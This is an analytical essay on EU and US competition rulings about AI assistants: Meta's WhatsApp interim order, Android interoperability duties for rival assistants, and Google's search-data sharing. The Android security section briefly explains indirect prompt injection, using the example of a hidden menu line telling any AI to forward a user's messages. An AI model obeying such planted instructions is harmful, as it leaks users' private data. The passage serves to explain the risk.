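The Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that assistants do not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access.

Meta is right that anyone can install ChatGPT as an app or open it in a browser. Under the older Bronner test, that availability would probably have decided the case in Meta's favour, but under Android Auto an obstacle to competitors can be enough for a finding of abuse. Finding an app, downloading it and creating an account is a small obstacle for someone who already wants ChatGPT, but a larger one for someone who has never heard of the assistant. Meta AI's users face no such obstacle on WhatsApp.

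The technical argument is that AI chatbots strain systems that Meta had not designed for them. This may well be true, since a shop might send a customer three messages about a parcel, while someone planning a holiday with an assistant might exchange fifty in an evening. However, the October clause excluded companies according to what they offered rather than their message volume, so a small assistant with a few hundred users had to leave while a bank with millions of customers could stay. A cap on traffic would have dealt with the strain more directly. Meta also readmitted the assistants in March for a fee, which suggests that its systems could carry them.

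### What a fair fee would be

Meta's third argument is the most interesting, because EU law does not generally entitle competitors to free access, and under Android Auto the owner may charge a fair price. In a statement quoted in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026), Meta also objected that OpenAI and "some of the largest companies in the world" would get a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it.

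Meta's argument has some merit, because OpenAI can afford to pay for messages and the order treats it the same as a start-up with ten employees. But the comparison with paying businesses is less straightforward than Meta implies. The order restores free "service messages", which are replies to a user who has written first. Before October 2025 WhatsApp did not charge other businesses for such replies either. It charged them mainly for messages they started, such as advertising. An assistant mostly answers questions, so it had been using the part of the product that was free to everyone.

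Ribera said Meta's fee was so high that it was "not economically sustainable for competitors", but she gave no figure. If the fee were charged per reply, developers would also lose the most money on their most active users. At five cents a reply, someone who asked ten questions a day would cost the developer €15 a month before any spending on computing. Poke, one of the complainants, told Ferrari and Crofts (2026) in *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action* that it was open to "reasonable" charges and preferred a price per user to a price per message.

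For its final decision, the Commission could check whether Meta AI would survive if it had to pay the same fee. EU law uses a similar test for a "margin squeeze", when a dominant company sells competitors something they need at a price that leaves them no room to make a profit. The test works well for telephone networks, where the owner also charges its own customers. It is harder to apply here because Meta AI is free to use, so almost any charge per message could look like a squeeze, even one that only covered Meta's costs. The Commission would have to estimate what a conversation is worth to Meta in advertising, training data and time spent in the app, and what it costs to carry the messages.

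The best defence of the zero price in the interim order is that nobody could have settled on a fair fee in a few months. The arguments over Microsoft's royalties had taken three and a half years. The Commission did not have to decide what was fair, because it restored the price that Meta itself had set before the dispute. But if the investigation runs until 2029, that price will have applied for three years without the Commission ever having to justify it as fair, and competitors may come to depend on it in that time.

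### Who came back

Poke said on 11 June, two days after the order, that it would return to WhatsApp in Europe. The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe* reports that ChatGPT returned on 13 July. People can send it text, pictures and voice messages without a ChatGPT account, or link an account so that it can draw on their earlier conversations. Copilot and Perplexity had also left in January, and it is unclear whether either has returned.

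The number of people using the returned assistants is also unclear. OpenAI's *1-800-ChatGPT*, a help page for the service, confirms the return and mentions usage limits but gives no user numbers. The earlier figure of 50 million is a poor guide because it included everyone who had ever used ChatGPT on WhatsApp, in any country. Many of them may have moved to OpenAI's own app, as the company had urged.

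In the chain from a legal duty to less steering, the order has secured access, and at least two competitors have used it, but it is not known whether users have followed. A rival assistant on WhatsApp is still only a contact that people have to look for, while Meta AI has a button in the search bar. People who add ChatGPT can easily compare the two assistants by asking both the same question without leaving the app, but most people who want a quick answer will probably press the button. The order does not address the button's position, which was the subject of Italy's original investigation. The Italian authority has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 to finish that investigation.

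ChatGPT's return is also limited to Europe. OpenAI determines access by the country code of the user's WhatsApp number, so two people in the same group chat may have different assistants available. Developers complained about Meta's terms to numerous competition authorities, many of which were willing to act quickly, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law*. In January 2026, Brazil's authority, CADE, ordered Meta to suspend the terms, days before the ban was due to take full effect. Meta can apply different terms in each country, so an order in one does not by itself help users in another.

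Meta challenged the Commission's order at the EU's General Court in August 2026. The order still applies during the appeal unless the court suspends it at Meta's request, as it did for IMS Health in 2001. Neither the announcement by Meta's lawyers, Slaughter and May, nor the report by Ferrari and Hirst (2026), *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*, mentions such a request. Meta may have judged that a request would fail, because the company would have to show that hosting the assistants during the case would do it serious and irreparable harm, and it had hosted them for free until January.

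### Eight months

The Commission issued its order less than eight months after Meta's new terms, and Italy acted in ten weeks. Both were very fast for antitrust. Enel waited more than six years for the judgment on Android Auto, and even the DMA investigation into Google's ranking took more than two. Still, by June most of the excluded assistants had spent almost five months either off WhatsApp or facing a fee they considered too high, which is a long time for a start-up.

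The Commission could have used this power more often, but it had done so only once before under the current procedure regulation, which has applied since 2004. That was in October 2019, when it ordered the chipmaker Broadcom to stop enforcing exclusivity terms in its contracts with makers of television boxes and modems. (The Commission's press release on WhatsApp misdates that order to 2009, and some news reports repeat the mistake.) Ribera said that the Commission would use interim measures again in similar circumstances.

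Interim orders call for caution because they restrict a company before anyone has established that it broke the law, and on thinner evidence than a full investigation would provide. If an order turns out to be wrong, the company may have no practical way to recover its losses.

The WhatsApp order avoided much of this risk because, as Ribera put it, Meta only had to "go back to what they were doing". Meta did not have to design anything or negotiate new terms, and the Commission could tell at once whether it had complied. Few disputes over AI assistants are so simple. If a platform has never admitted competitors, there are no earlier terms to restore, and an authority has to specify which features the platform must open, how they should work and what protections are acceptable. This is the case on Android phones, where Google had from the start reserved for its own services several functions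 that rival assistants need.

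## Android and rival AI assistants

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission specified how Google must open eleven Android features to rival AI assistants. It acted under Article 6(7) of the DMA, the duty of vertical interoperability. Because this is a specification decision, it binds Google but carries no fine. (A second decision of the same day concerns Google's search data.)

The European Commission has six months to make a decision of this kind. It opened the proceedings on 27 January 2026 and published draft measures for comment on 27 April, according to its *DMA.100220*. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a summary of the final decision, reports that around 60% of European mobile users have Android devices, which makes these devices a key channel for AI services.

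### Ordering dinner by voice

Suppose a woman driving home with her phone in her bag wants to ask ChatGPT, rather than Gemini, to have her usual Thai dinner delivered at seven. The Commission sorts the eleven features into four groups (invocation, context, actions and resources), and her order can fail at any of them.

Invocation is how a user activates an assistant. Many Android phones have a low-power chip that can listen for a wake word such as "Hey Google" even when the screen is off, and Google kept this for its own assistants. A rival that wants to listen all the time has to keep the ordinary microphone open and replace Gemini as the phone's default assistant. The other invocation feature is a long press on the home button or navigation handle, which Google has used for its own search tool. Without these features, a driver who wants to use a rival assistant would have to stop, unlock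 her phone and find the app, so she will probably say "Hey Google" instead.

Next, the assistant needs context to identify "the usual". The delivery app may store the driver's past orders on her phone, and Android lets Google's services search such data in one central place, while a rival has to connect to each app separately. Two more features draw on what is happening at that moment. Context-aware intelligence, as the Commission calls it, lets an assistant combine signals such as location and screen contents to make unprompted suggestions. Ambient data is a live stream from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers. With these features, an assistant might detect a message saying that a guest with a peanut allergy is coming and propose a different dish. Without them, the driver has to dictate the restaurant, the dish and the address, and the assistant has no information about the allergy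 unless she mentions it.

The assistant then has to place the order. If the delivery app offers a ready-made function, the assistant can call it, as Gemini already can. Google must make eight of its own apps available in this way, including Gmail, Calendar, Maps and Messages. If the app offers no such function, the assistant can use screen automation to open the app in a separate virtual window and tap through it as a person would. A third feature, system integration, lets the assistant change the phone's settings, for example to switch off "do not disturb" before the courier calls. If an assistant can't use any of these features, the driver has to place the order herself, though the assistant can still recommend a meal.

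Finally, rival assistants need to be able to finish tasks in the background. Android limits what apps can do there, partly to save battery, so a rival assistant placing an order might be stopped before it has paid. Google must apply the same background rules to rivals as to its own apps. It must also give them equal access to the small AI models already on the phone, such as Gemini Nano, and let them install their own. Models on the phone can respond faster than those in a distant data centre, and they work without an internet connection.

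Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the decision, argues that a gap at any single stage would make competition on the merits unrealistic. This is convincing for carrying out tasks but less so for answering questions. *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (2026), by Kleidermacher and Liderman, who work on Android security at Google, points out that tens of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android every day without any special access. The decision therefore matters most for assistants that carry out tasks.

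Assistants can also steer users more strongly there. A driver who asks only for "some Thai food" lets the assistant choose the restaurant and may never see the alternatives. Opening Android lets her use another company's assistant instead of Google's, but it does not require either company to choose well or explain its choice.

### Deadlines and general duties

The April draft set deadlines in early 2027, but Google now has until 1 August 2027 to build the features into Android 18, the next major version. It must let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time by Android 19, and no later than 1 August 2028. During the extra year, a user who wants to activate a rival by voice may have to stop activating Gemini that way, which makes it harder to use both and compare them.

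Some duties apply to all eleven features:

- Google must provide them free of charge on all Android devices, including those of other manufacturers, and may not pass the work on to those manufacturers.
- A rival's access must be as effective as Google's own, without cumbersome settings or extra steps for the user. Google cannot make it depend on the rival being the default assistant.
- Google must supply complete documentation and technical help, and let developers test the features before release.
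- When Google adds a function to one of the features, rivals must get it at the same time as Google's own services.

The last duty is meant to stop Google from getting around the decision by letting rivals catch up with last year's Gemini while the current one moves ahead. If Google invents a feature that fits none of the eleven, Article 6(7) still applies, but the Commission may have to start another procedure to settle the details.

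Phone makers can still pre-install an assistant, make it the default and charge for that position. A rival could therefore have all the technical access it needs but depend on users to find it.

### Google's security objection

Google objected on the day of the decision. In *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, the company said that assistants already use Android's capabilities safely because phone makers help to vet them, and that the ruling would give outside apps powerful permissions without this check. Kleidermacher and Liderman set out the full argument in August, and twelve outside security specialists co-signed it.

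Android normally keeps each app in a "sandbox", where it can reach only its own data and whatever the user has allowed it to use. But an assistant that can read the screen and press buttons can do most of what the phone's owner can do, possibly including opening a banking app.

Even an honest developer's assistant can be dangerous if someone else takes control of it. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the assistant will read. For example, a restaurant's online menu might contain a line, invisible to customers, instructing any AI to forward the user's recent messages to a stranger. The assistant may treat that line as a command, and companies have only partial defences against such attacks. Google's Gemini faces the same risk. This is a reason to test every assistant that acts for users, but it does not by itself justify giving Gemini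 access that others lack.

Kleidermacher and Liderman are especially worried about ambient data, because Google is not allowed to require certification for access to it. They warn that "any unvetted app" could get continuous, hidden access to microphones and screens. "Hidden" seems too strong, since the European Commission says that rivals get this access under the same conditions for user consent and awareness as Google. If Android shows a warning light when Gemini is listening, it can show one for rival assistants too, though this would do little for users who have been told to ignore it.

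That problem is worse with screen automation. Google may require certification for this feature, but according to Kleidermacher and Liderman, the decision also obliges it to let users bypass that requirement for any app. A fraudster posing as a bank's security department could talk a customer through the bypass and then operate the phone remotely. Android's accessibility services, which Google built for people with disabilities, already have a similar weakness. They let an app read the screen and press buttons once the user agrees, and banking malware has exploited them for years. The concern is therefore well founded, though Google manages the risk from accessibility services with warnings and restrictions rather than withdrawing them.

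One argument for the bypass is that, without it, hobbyists and small developers would need a certificate for software that people want to run on their own phones. The Open Home Foundation, which supports Home Assistant, a free program for controlling household devices, welcomes the decision from this perspective in *A big win for Android interoperability*. It judges that the benefits of the new access far outweigh the risks.

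Much of the dispute is about how far consent protects people. Ashwini Rao, a co-signatory, warns that users will tire of approving each step of a long task and agree to everything. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), part of its review of the DMA, gives figures suggesting that many users do refuse. When gatekeepers had to ask permission to combine personal data from different services, more than 45% of users refused in some cases, and up to 90% on some consent screens. But those users lost little by refusing. Someone who has just installed an assistant to order dinner will want to agree so that it works, and a fraud victim will agree because the fraudster tells them to.

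Google also sees a conflict with other EU law. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to design them securely. DEKRA, a testing company, argues that the Act aims to minimise a device's exposure, while the DMA opens powerful functions to outsiders. The Commission replies that the Act and EU data-protection law continue to apply. They do, but this leaves open how engineers should handle a function that is useful to rivals precisely because it exposes more of the phone.

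Google's evidence is less specific than its argument. Kleidermacher and Liderman cite an estimate of $442 billion lost to scams worldwide in one year. That figure covers fraud in general and does not measure how much more fraud would occur if rival assistants had Gemini's access. Hardly any outside assistant has had such access, so there is almost no direct evidence. Several co-signatories work for companies that test or certify products, which gives them relevant expertise and perhaps an interest in certification. They endorsed Google's call to consult security specialists closely, not every claim in the post.

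Apple (2026) raised many of the same concerns in its response to the April draft, warning of accidental or unauthorised audio recording and of privacy risks from access to apps' data. Apple has a stake in the outcome because Article 6(7) also applies to the iPhone.

### What a gatekeeper may do to protect the phone

Google can respond to such risks under an exception in Article 6(7), which allows "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the system's integrity. The scope of this exception depends on whether "integrity" means only that the system works properly or also that the user's data and money are safe.

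The Commission had taken a strict view in March 2025, when it adopted two decisions on Apple. Wolters Kluwer's *All for one and one for none* notes that one covered iPhone features for connected devices, such as smartwatches and headphones, and the other how Apple handles developers' requests for access. In the decision on features, the Commission recognised a broad right under which Apple cannot limit which eligible companies, products or uses benefit from a feature available to Apple itself. Letting a gatekeeper assess applicants one by one would bring back the case-by-case analysis that legislators had rejected.

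The same decision left little room for the integrity defence. The Commission said legislators had considered cyber security and data protection as justifications but chose only integrity. Apple also could not refuse others because it did not trust them, since an outsider cannot verify whether such distrust is reasonable.

The Commission was more accommodating with Android, letting Google restrict five of the eleven features to assistants that meet certain privacy, security and integrity standards.

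| Group | Open to any app the user allows | Google may require certification |
|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Wake words; long press on the home button or navigation handle | None |
| Context | Live input from microphone, camera, screen and speakers | App data stored on the phone; context-aware intelligence |
| Actions | None | Functions inside apps; screen automation; system settings |
| Resources | Google's on-device models; rivals' own on-device models; background running | None |

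Google must publish draft terms for certification by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. Developers can apply to Google or to an independent certifier, and either must answer within four weeks. The criteria must be objective and non-discriminatory, and Google may not add commercial conditions.

### Who controls certification

Wolters Kluwer objects that this gives Google back much of the control that the Commission denied Apple. The five features include everything an assistant needs to act and much of what it needs to understand the user. A rival assistant without a certificate could not use the new features to order dinner for a driver, even if it could hear the request.

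Some of the criteria are also vague. An assistant may have to show "advanced reasoning capabilities" and be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", meaning the risks of an AI acting on its own. Google fills in the details, approves the outside certifiers, can revoke certificates and chooses the body that hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that could harm users, but the measures do not define how strong that evidence must be. Even a short suspension might lead people who rely on an assistant every day to replace it.

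Google makes nearly the opposite complaint, that outside certifiers could admit an assistant without any oversight by Google or the phone makers. Both accounts can be true if Google chooses the certifiers and can intervene after an approval, but does not examine each approved assistant itself. Google wants the final say on every approval, which would put it in charge of admitting its competitors.

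The final scheme may also be harder to supervise than the April draft. The draft often required Google to provide an API, a documented set of commands that outside software can use. Any developer can try a documented command and complain if it fails. The final decision keeps a general duty to provide relevant APIs, but for wake words and some other features it describes only the required result. To check that result, the Commission may have to compare how Gemini and its rivals perform on real phones. The Commission also dropped a requirement for public versions of all Google's progress reports. Google now has to supply one only for the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for others.

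If the Commission ordered a specific API, Google could supply it but make it too slow to be useful. A duty to provide equally effective access would prohibit this and still let engineers find a safer design. Wolters Kluwer gives less weight to this advantage of specifying results. The loss of public reports is harder to defend, because rivals are better placed than officials to notice what is missing.

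Certification itself seems justified for screen automation. A smartwatch that shows messages can leak them, but an assistant that controls the screen can also send messages, spend money and carry a mistake from one app into the next. The user cannot tell from a consent screen whether the assistant resists hidden instructions. Wolters Kluwer considers this difference in risk the more likely explanation for the Commission's change of approach. The difference does not explain all five restrictions equally well. System integration includes changing the display's brightness and turning off Bluetooth, and a full examination of the developer looks excessive for these functions.

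Putting Gemini through the same tests would be a useful check. If Gemini failed a requirement, Google could hardly argue that the requirement was strictly necessary for everyone else. The draft terms due in February should show whether Google plans to apply them to Gemini.

### Features that Apple keeps out of the EU

Google launched Gemini's system-level features in Europe and is now adapting them to the DMA. Apple, by contrast, said that Siri AI, the new version of its assistant, would not be available in the EU when iOS 27 launched. According to MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026), Apple argued that the DMA would force it to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access to a user's device". It had proposed a "Trusted System Agent" that would let rival assistants use the same capabilities as Siri AI more safely.

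The Commission says Apple failed to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards and then asked for a blanket exemption, which the Commission refused. *European Commission* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, notes that Apple has not shared technical details of its proposal, so outsiders can hardly judge which side was more reasonable.

Apple had withheld or delayed features in the EU before Siri AI. In 2024 it launched iPhone Mirroring, which lets people view and control their phone from a Mac, only outside the EU, and in 2025 it delayed live translation through AirPods there. In a narrow sense, withholding a feature complies with Article 6(7), since a gatekeeper has to share only what its own services can use. It also removes an advantage Apple would have had over other assistants. But rivals gain no new access, and European users go without a product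 available elsewhere.

Daring Fireball expects a similar outcome on Android, with new AI features reaching the EU late or never because Google would not hold them back worldwide while it prepared access for rivals. The duty to share new functions with rivals at the same time does create an incentive to delay or withhold them in the EU. Google is less likely to remove what Gemini can already do on European phones, if only because users would notice. The harm to users would depend on the feature, since they would lose less from a late translation tool than from an assistant that never arrived.

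According to the blog, the most likely outcome is that Google will build all the features and no major assistant will use them. Apple had to allow other companies' browser engines on iPhones in the EU, but none had appeared by July 2026 because a separate browser for one region was not worth the cost. The comparison is a fair warning, but it probably overstates the problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic already have Android apps, and adding a wake word to an existing app is much less work than building and maintaining a second browser. Screen automation would take more work, and certification would add to it, so rivals may adopt the simpler features and leave the others to Gemini.

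### The court cases and the first steps

Apple challenged the March 2025 measures at the EU's General Court in 2025, and that case still appears to be undecided. On 8 July 2026, Apple lost a separate case when the court upheld its designation as a gatekeeper for iOS and the App Store, as Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports. Article 6(7)'s duty applies only to operating systems that the Commission has designated, so a win would have freed the iPhone from it. Apple could appeal only on points of law, within two months and ten days of being notified of the ruling.

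Google announced on 29 September 2026 that it was appealing against both July decisions. The case is before the General Court, according to *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (Sood, 2026). *Google appeals against EU order to share data* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that Google maintains Android is already open, and that its competition director, Oliver Bethell, said the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android". His more detailed objections concerned search data.

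The decision still applies during the appeal, so Google has to keep preparing. The Commission requires regular progress reports over two years. By early December 2026, neither Google nor the Commission appears to have announced a finished feature, though none was due by then. Google's draft certification terms are due two months later, and rival assistants may not be able to use the new features for tasks such as ordering food until August 2027.

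## Google's search data in Europe and the United States

An AI assistant that can hear a voice command and control a phone still usually has to search the web to find good information on anything recent. Google has by far the largest record of what people search for and which results satisfy them. The European Commission and an American court have each ordered Google to share parts of that record with competitors.

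### How searches improve a search engine

Desfontaines, in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, gives an example from his own browsing. He typed "grand prix" and within two seconds changed it to "grand prix attack", the name of a chess opening. He opened a page on chess.com and left after 1.5 seconds, spent 38 seconds on a Reddit page, then clicked on a video and did not return to the search results. Google could learn that some people who type "grand prix" want chess rather than motor racing, that the chess.com page is less useful than it looks, and that the video probably answered the question.

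Google would benefit from a feedback loop even if it had never broken a rule. An engine with hundreds of millions of users collects enough search data to rank results well, and good results attract more users, who generate more data. A smaller engine improves more slowly, so its results stay worse and it stays small.

Search data matters most for rare queries, which engineers call the long tail. Any engine can answer "capital of Switzerland", but 15% of the queries Google receives each day are new to it, according to Desfontaines. PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*, an account of the Commission's decision, reports that 80% to 90% of the different queries typed into Google over 13 months each came from a single user. An engine with a twentieth of Google's users will hardly ever see most of them.

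Google has about 90% of the search market worldwide and Microsoft's Bing about 5%. The Commission thinks this advantage extends to AI. It says Google's chatbots are better at finding web content than ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Vibe because they benefit from Google's search data.

### How much more data would help

It is less clear how much a smaller engine would gain from Google's records. The companies that might receive them consider them very valuable, rating data on paid results 4.4 and data on how long users look at a results page 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. But these companies had good reason to give high ratings to data they hoped to get cheaply, and the ratings do not show how much their search results would improve.

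Other evidence suggests that the gain may be modest. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025) uses Microsoft's search logs to estimate that giving Bing Google's query and click data might have only a limited effect on market shares. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) notes that one of Google's newer ranking models needed a hundredth of the data used for earlier models and still gave better results.

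Neither finding shows how much shared data would help a small company. Bing already has far more data than a new engine, so it has less to gain. Google could choose its hundredth from an enormous pool that included many rare queries. Shared data will probably improve answers to unusual questions more than it changes market shares, which also depend on users' habits and default settings.

### Google's first offer

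Google opened a licensing programme in March 2024, the day before its duty to share search data under Article 6(11) of the DMA took effect. To protect privacy, it released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months.

This rule removed between 90% and 100% of distinct queries, but only 30% to 40% of total searches, because a few popular queries account for much of the traffic. Competitors therefore got mostly queries they already saw. Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* (2026) gives the example of "best climbing gym Vienna 2026", which Google might have discarded because few people typed those exact words, even though the query reveals nothing about the person searching.

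The data was also 4.5 months old on average and gave only average positions and total clicks, so a competitor could not tell what any one searcher had done next. A company with search revenue between €50 million and €500 million would have paid about €3.3 million for each quarter's full dataset. Google excluded AI chatbots from the programme, arguing that they were virtual assistants and not search engines. In more than two years the programme attracted one licensee, which bought only a small sample.

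### What Google must now share

The decision of 16 July 2026 requires Google to share, in anonymised form, the data it collects to improve its own search engine. Each record will contain a query, its language, the type of device and a rough location. It will also include the results shown, their positions on the page, what the user clicked and how long the user stayed. Google must include searches that produced AI-written answers on its results pages. The Commission also considers the Gemini chatbot a route into Google Search, but left the terms for sharing Gemini's data to later talks.

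Google must supply the records in daily batches, at least seven days after each search. It does not have to reveal its ranking algorithm or hand over its index, the database of web pages it searches.

A recipient of Google's search data must offer a search engine in the EU, and the European Commission counts chatbots that search the web as search engines. The recipient needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have offered search there for two years or, if founded less than two years ago, have raised more than €50 million. Companies under EU sanctions or controlled by a country that poses a serious security risk do not qualify.

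Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* objects that Google has to judge whether a foreign state controls an applicant, a task that governments normally perform with intelligence Google lacks. It also warns that the thresholds may shut out technically excellent companies with little money. The Commission concedes that some genuine newcomers will not meet the thresholds, but hopes that larger recipients will supply them with better search results.

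Chatbot developers may use Google's data to improve what their systems find on the web, but not to train the general-purpose language model that writes the answer. The data could help a chatbot find better sources on heat pumps, but the wording of its answer will still depend on the developer's own training. The ban also limits the data to its intended purpose of supporting competition in search. Auditors will have to check compliance inside each company, since a chatbot's answers don't reveal what data its model was trained on.

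### Paying for the data

Google wanted a price that reflected the data's value, but had no obvious market to compare with. Its own estimates, based on different benchmarks, ran as high as $20–25 billion. The Commission based the price on cost instead. Google may charge for preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a return no higher than its average cost of capital. It may add a margin for recipients as large as a gatekeeper, so Microsoft might pay more than the Berlin search engine Ecosia.

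The low price is unlikely to stop Google from collecting data that its own search engine needs. But as Wolters Kluwer points out, a company that earns almost nothing from licences has a strong incentive to delay them or make the data less useful. *Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026), the International Center for Law & Economics' response to the April draft, argues more broadly that the law is meant to give competitors access to data, and that the Commission risks using it to make them succeed. This objection has some merit where the Commission judges Google's terms by how many companies accept them. But Google's offer attracted one customer in two years, so it can hardly have given competitors much access.

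### Separating searches from searchers

People type things into search engines that they would not tell a friend. In 2006 the internet company AOL published search logs after replacing each user's name with a number. Journalists identified one user by combining her searches about numb fingers, single men, a local landscaper and a family surname.

The Commission's method is meant to prevent this. For each day's records, Google must take five steps:

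1. It deletes account names, IP addresses, device identifiers and exact times, and puts the records in random order.
2. It splits each query into single words and longer items such as full names and street addresses. If 50 or fewer signed-in users searched for any one of these in the past 13 months, it drops the record.
3. It drops queries longer than 95% of the different queries in the same language.
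4. It checks that at least 1,000 signed-in users share the record's language, location and type of device. If too few do, it makes the location less precise or drops the record.
5. It links up to three queries if the user was plainly rewording the same search.

The second step keeps the climbing gym search because many people have searched for each of its words. It also keeps the search "Kylian Mbappé". The Commission reads the law as protecting the person who searches, not the person they search for. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, still protects Mbappé.

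To illustrate the fourth step with invented numbers, suppose three people in one region of Austria look for advice about a noisy heat pump on the same day.

| Language and device | Users in the region that day | Users in Austria that day | What competitors receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, phone | 40,000 | 1,500,000 | The record, with the region |
| Turkish, phone | 700 | 30,000 | The record, with only "Austria" as the location |
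| Icelandic, tablet | 2 | 40 | Nothing |

Without this step, an employee at a rival search engine who knew that a neighbour searched in Icelandic on a tablet could have narrowed the records down to two people. Each group must have at least 1,000 users, up from 50 in the Commission's April draft, and the Commission says 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000. *Anonymizing Search* (Jerome, 2026) describes a similar scheme that also uses groups of 1,000. Its word filter is looser and keeps words that appear in more than ten queries.

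### Could someone still identify a searcher?

Large groups do not protect a user whose query reveals who they are. Suppose a teacher searches for a divorce lawyer and includes the name of her village and the words "primary school". Every word is common, so the record passes the filter, but a colleague who saw it might guess who wrote it. Wolters Kluwer identifies this gap, which the Commission did not close when it tightened the draft.

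Google said its engineers had needed less than two hours to re-identify people from data treated under the April draft. According to PPC Land, the Commission replied that Google had used 10 to 15 engineers and outside experts, had tested for at least two months in all, and had selected worst cases. Google had not shown that anyone could find a chosen person's searches or identify users on a large scale. It had also not published its method, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Desfontaines says the Commission did change the measures where Google's experiments revealed too much risk, for example by using larger regions and removing the web addresses behind ads.

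Experts working for the Commission tested whether someone could piece together a person's separate queries, as in the AOL case. The success rate was as low as 10% for queries on loosely related topics in a group of 1,000, and close to chance for unrelated queries. For very similar queries in groups of 5,000, it was about 50%, which the experts' report had wrongly given as 20%. This higher rate is less worrying than it sounds, because two nearly identical searches reveal little more than one, and a profile becomes dangerous when it connects different facts about a person, such as their illness, surname and street.

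The legal dispute is over how anonymous the data must be before it leaves Google. Google argues that identifying people must be practically impossible by then, and that a contract cannot make identifiable data anonymous. The Commission accepts a small remaining risk and relies on contracts to reduce it further. Recipients must keep the data separate from their other systems, may not try to identify anyone, and must delete the data after 13 months. An independent auditor must approve their safeguards before they receive the full dataset, and must check those safeguards every year.

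Wolters Kluwer has published both views. The June article argues that the GDPR test is only whether identification is reasonably likely in the circumstances, so contracts and audits are relevant. The later article calls the improvements welcome but doubts that the DMA can apply a lower standard than the GDPR, and leaves open whether the measures meet that standard. CIPL, a privacy think tank that supports sharing the data, criticises the EU in *A Single Standard for Anonymisation* (2026) for defining anonymisation in three processes that are "not always in step".

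Many of these experts have ties to one side. Desfontaines helped design the method as a paid adviser to the Commission. Alphabet contacted more than 60 outside parties about the public consultation on the draft, and at least 30 of them responded. Alphabet confirmed that it had paid several respondents to take part.

The method seems to protect well against profiling, which would do the most harm. It is weaker against a curious employee who comes across one revealing query. Audits may discourage that employee, but the teacher cannot opt out of having her searches shared and would probably never find out.

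### What the data loses

Privacy protection also makes the data less useful. Google can link a user's searches over a whole evening, while its competitors will see at most three linked queries. The filter on rare words removes passport numbers, but also the typing errors from which a search engine learns to correct spelling. It removes between 10% and 20% of distinct queries, a small loss compared with Google's original method.

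The length limit may matter more for AI. For English it is somewhere between 50 and 75 characters, according to Desfontaines. "Heat pump for old house" is short enough. But people often write to a chatbot in full sentences, and "which heat pump should I buy for a 1930s house with no floor insulation and small radiators" is over 90 characters long. So chatbot developers will receive few examples of the kind of question their own users ask.

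Speakers of small languages will also benefit less, as the Icelandic searcher in the example shows. The seven-day delay means competitors cannot use the data to learn what people want to read about today's news.

### The January start and the appeal

Google must set its final prices and start sharing search data in January 2027. On its programme page, it promised licence terms from 17 September 2026 and data samples from 16 November. Google also warns there that the measures require it to hand over personal data first and then rely on recipients to prevent people from being re-identified.

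Google makes the same argument in its appeal. *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the company's objection to sharing private search history "without sufficient anonymization". Wolters Kluwer notes that the January deadline can be delayed if Google fails to propose a suitable pricing method, and that competitors have no right to the data in the meantime.

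### The American ruling on default search engines

In the United States, Google's duty to share search data comes from a court order. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had broken section 2 of the Sherman Act. For more than a decade, Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers billions of dollars to make its search engine the default (Mehta, 2025, *United States v. Google LLC*). In his view, these agreements had kept competitors from building the scale they needed to improve, so the feedback loop was part of the case against Google.

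Mehta decided on remedies in September 2025, and the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), dated 5 December, made them binding. Google may still pay to be the default, but no such agreement may last longer than a year. It may not require phone makers to install Google Search, Chrome or Gemini in order to license its Play app store, and it may not pay a company to keep a competitor's search engine or AI product off its devices. Mehta included Gemini so that Google could not win the market for AI assistants with the contracts that had protected its search engine.

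Google must also share two kinds of data with "qualified competitors" at marginal cost. One is a list of the web pages in its index, with a spam score for each page and the dates when Google first saw and last visited it. A small company could use the list to decide which pages to collect, though it would still have to collect them. The other is the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed, two systems that help Google rank results. Google must provide the user data at least twice, and the court will decide how often after that.

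Competitors can also get live search results from Google, an arrangement called syndication. A small engine sends its user's query to Google and displays the results. In the first year, it may do this for up to 40% of its American queries. This limit then falls over five years, so that the competitor has to build its own search technology.

### Why Google kept Chrome

The government had also asked the court to make Google sell Chrome. Mehta refused because Google had broken the law through its contracts, not its ownership of the browser. NTD's *Federal Judge Orders Google to Share Data With Search Competitors* quotes him as saying the government "overreached" in seeking to force the sale of assets that Google "did not use to effect any illegal restraints". He also thought a sale would be messy and risky.

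This follows from the way American courts match a remedy to the violation, but the one-year limit has no effect on Chrome, because Google needs no contract to make its own search engine the default there. Chrome users will still start with Google unless they change the setting.

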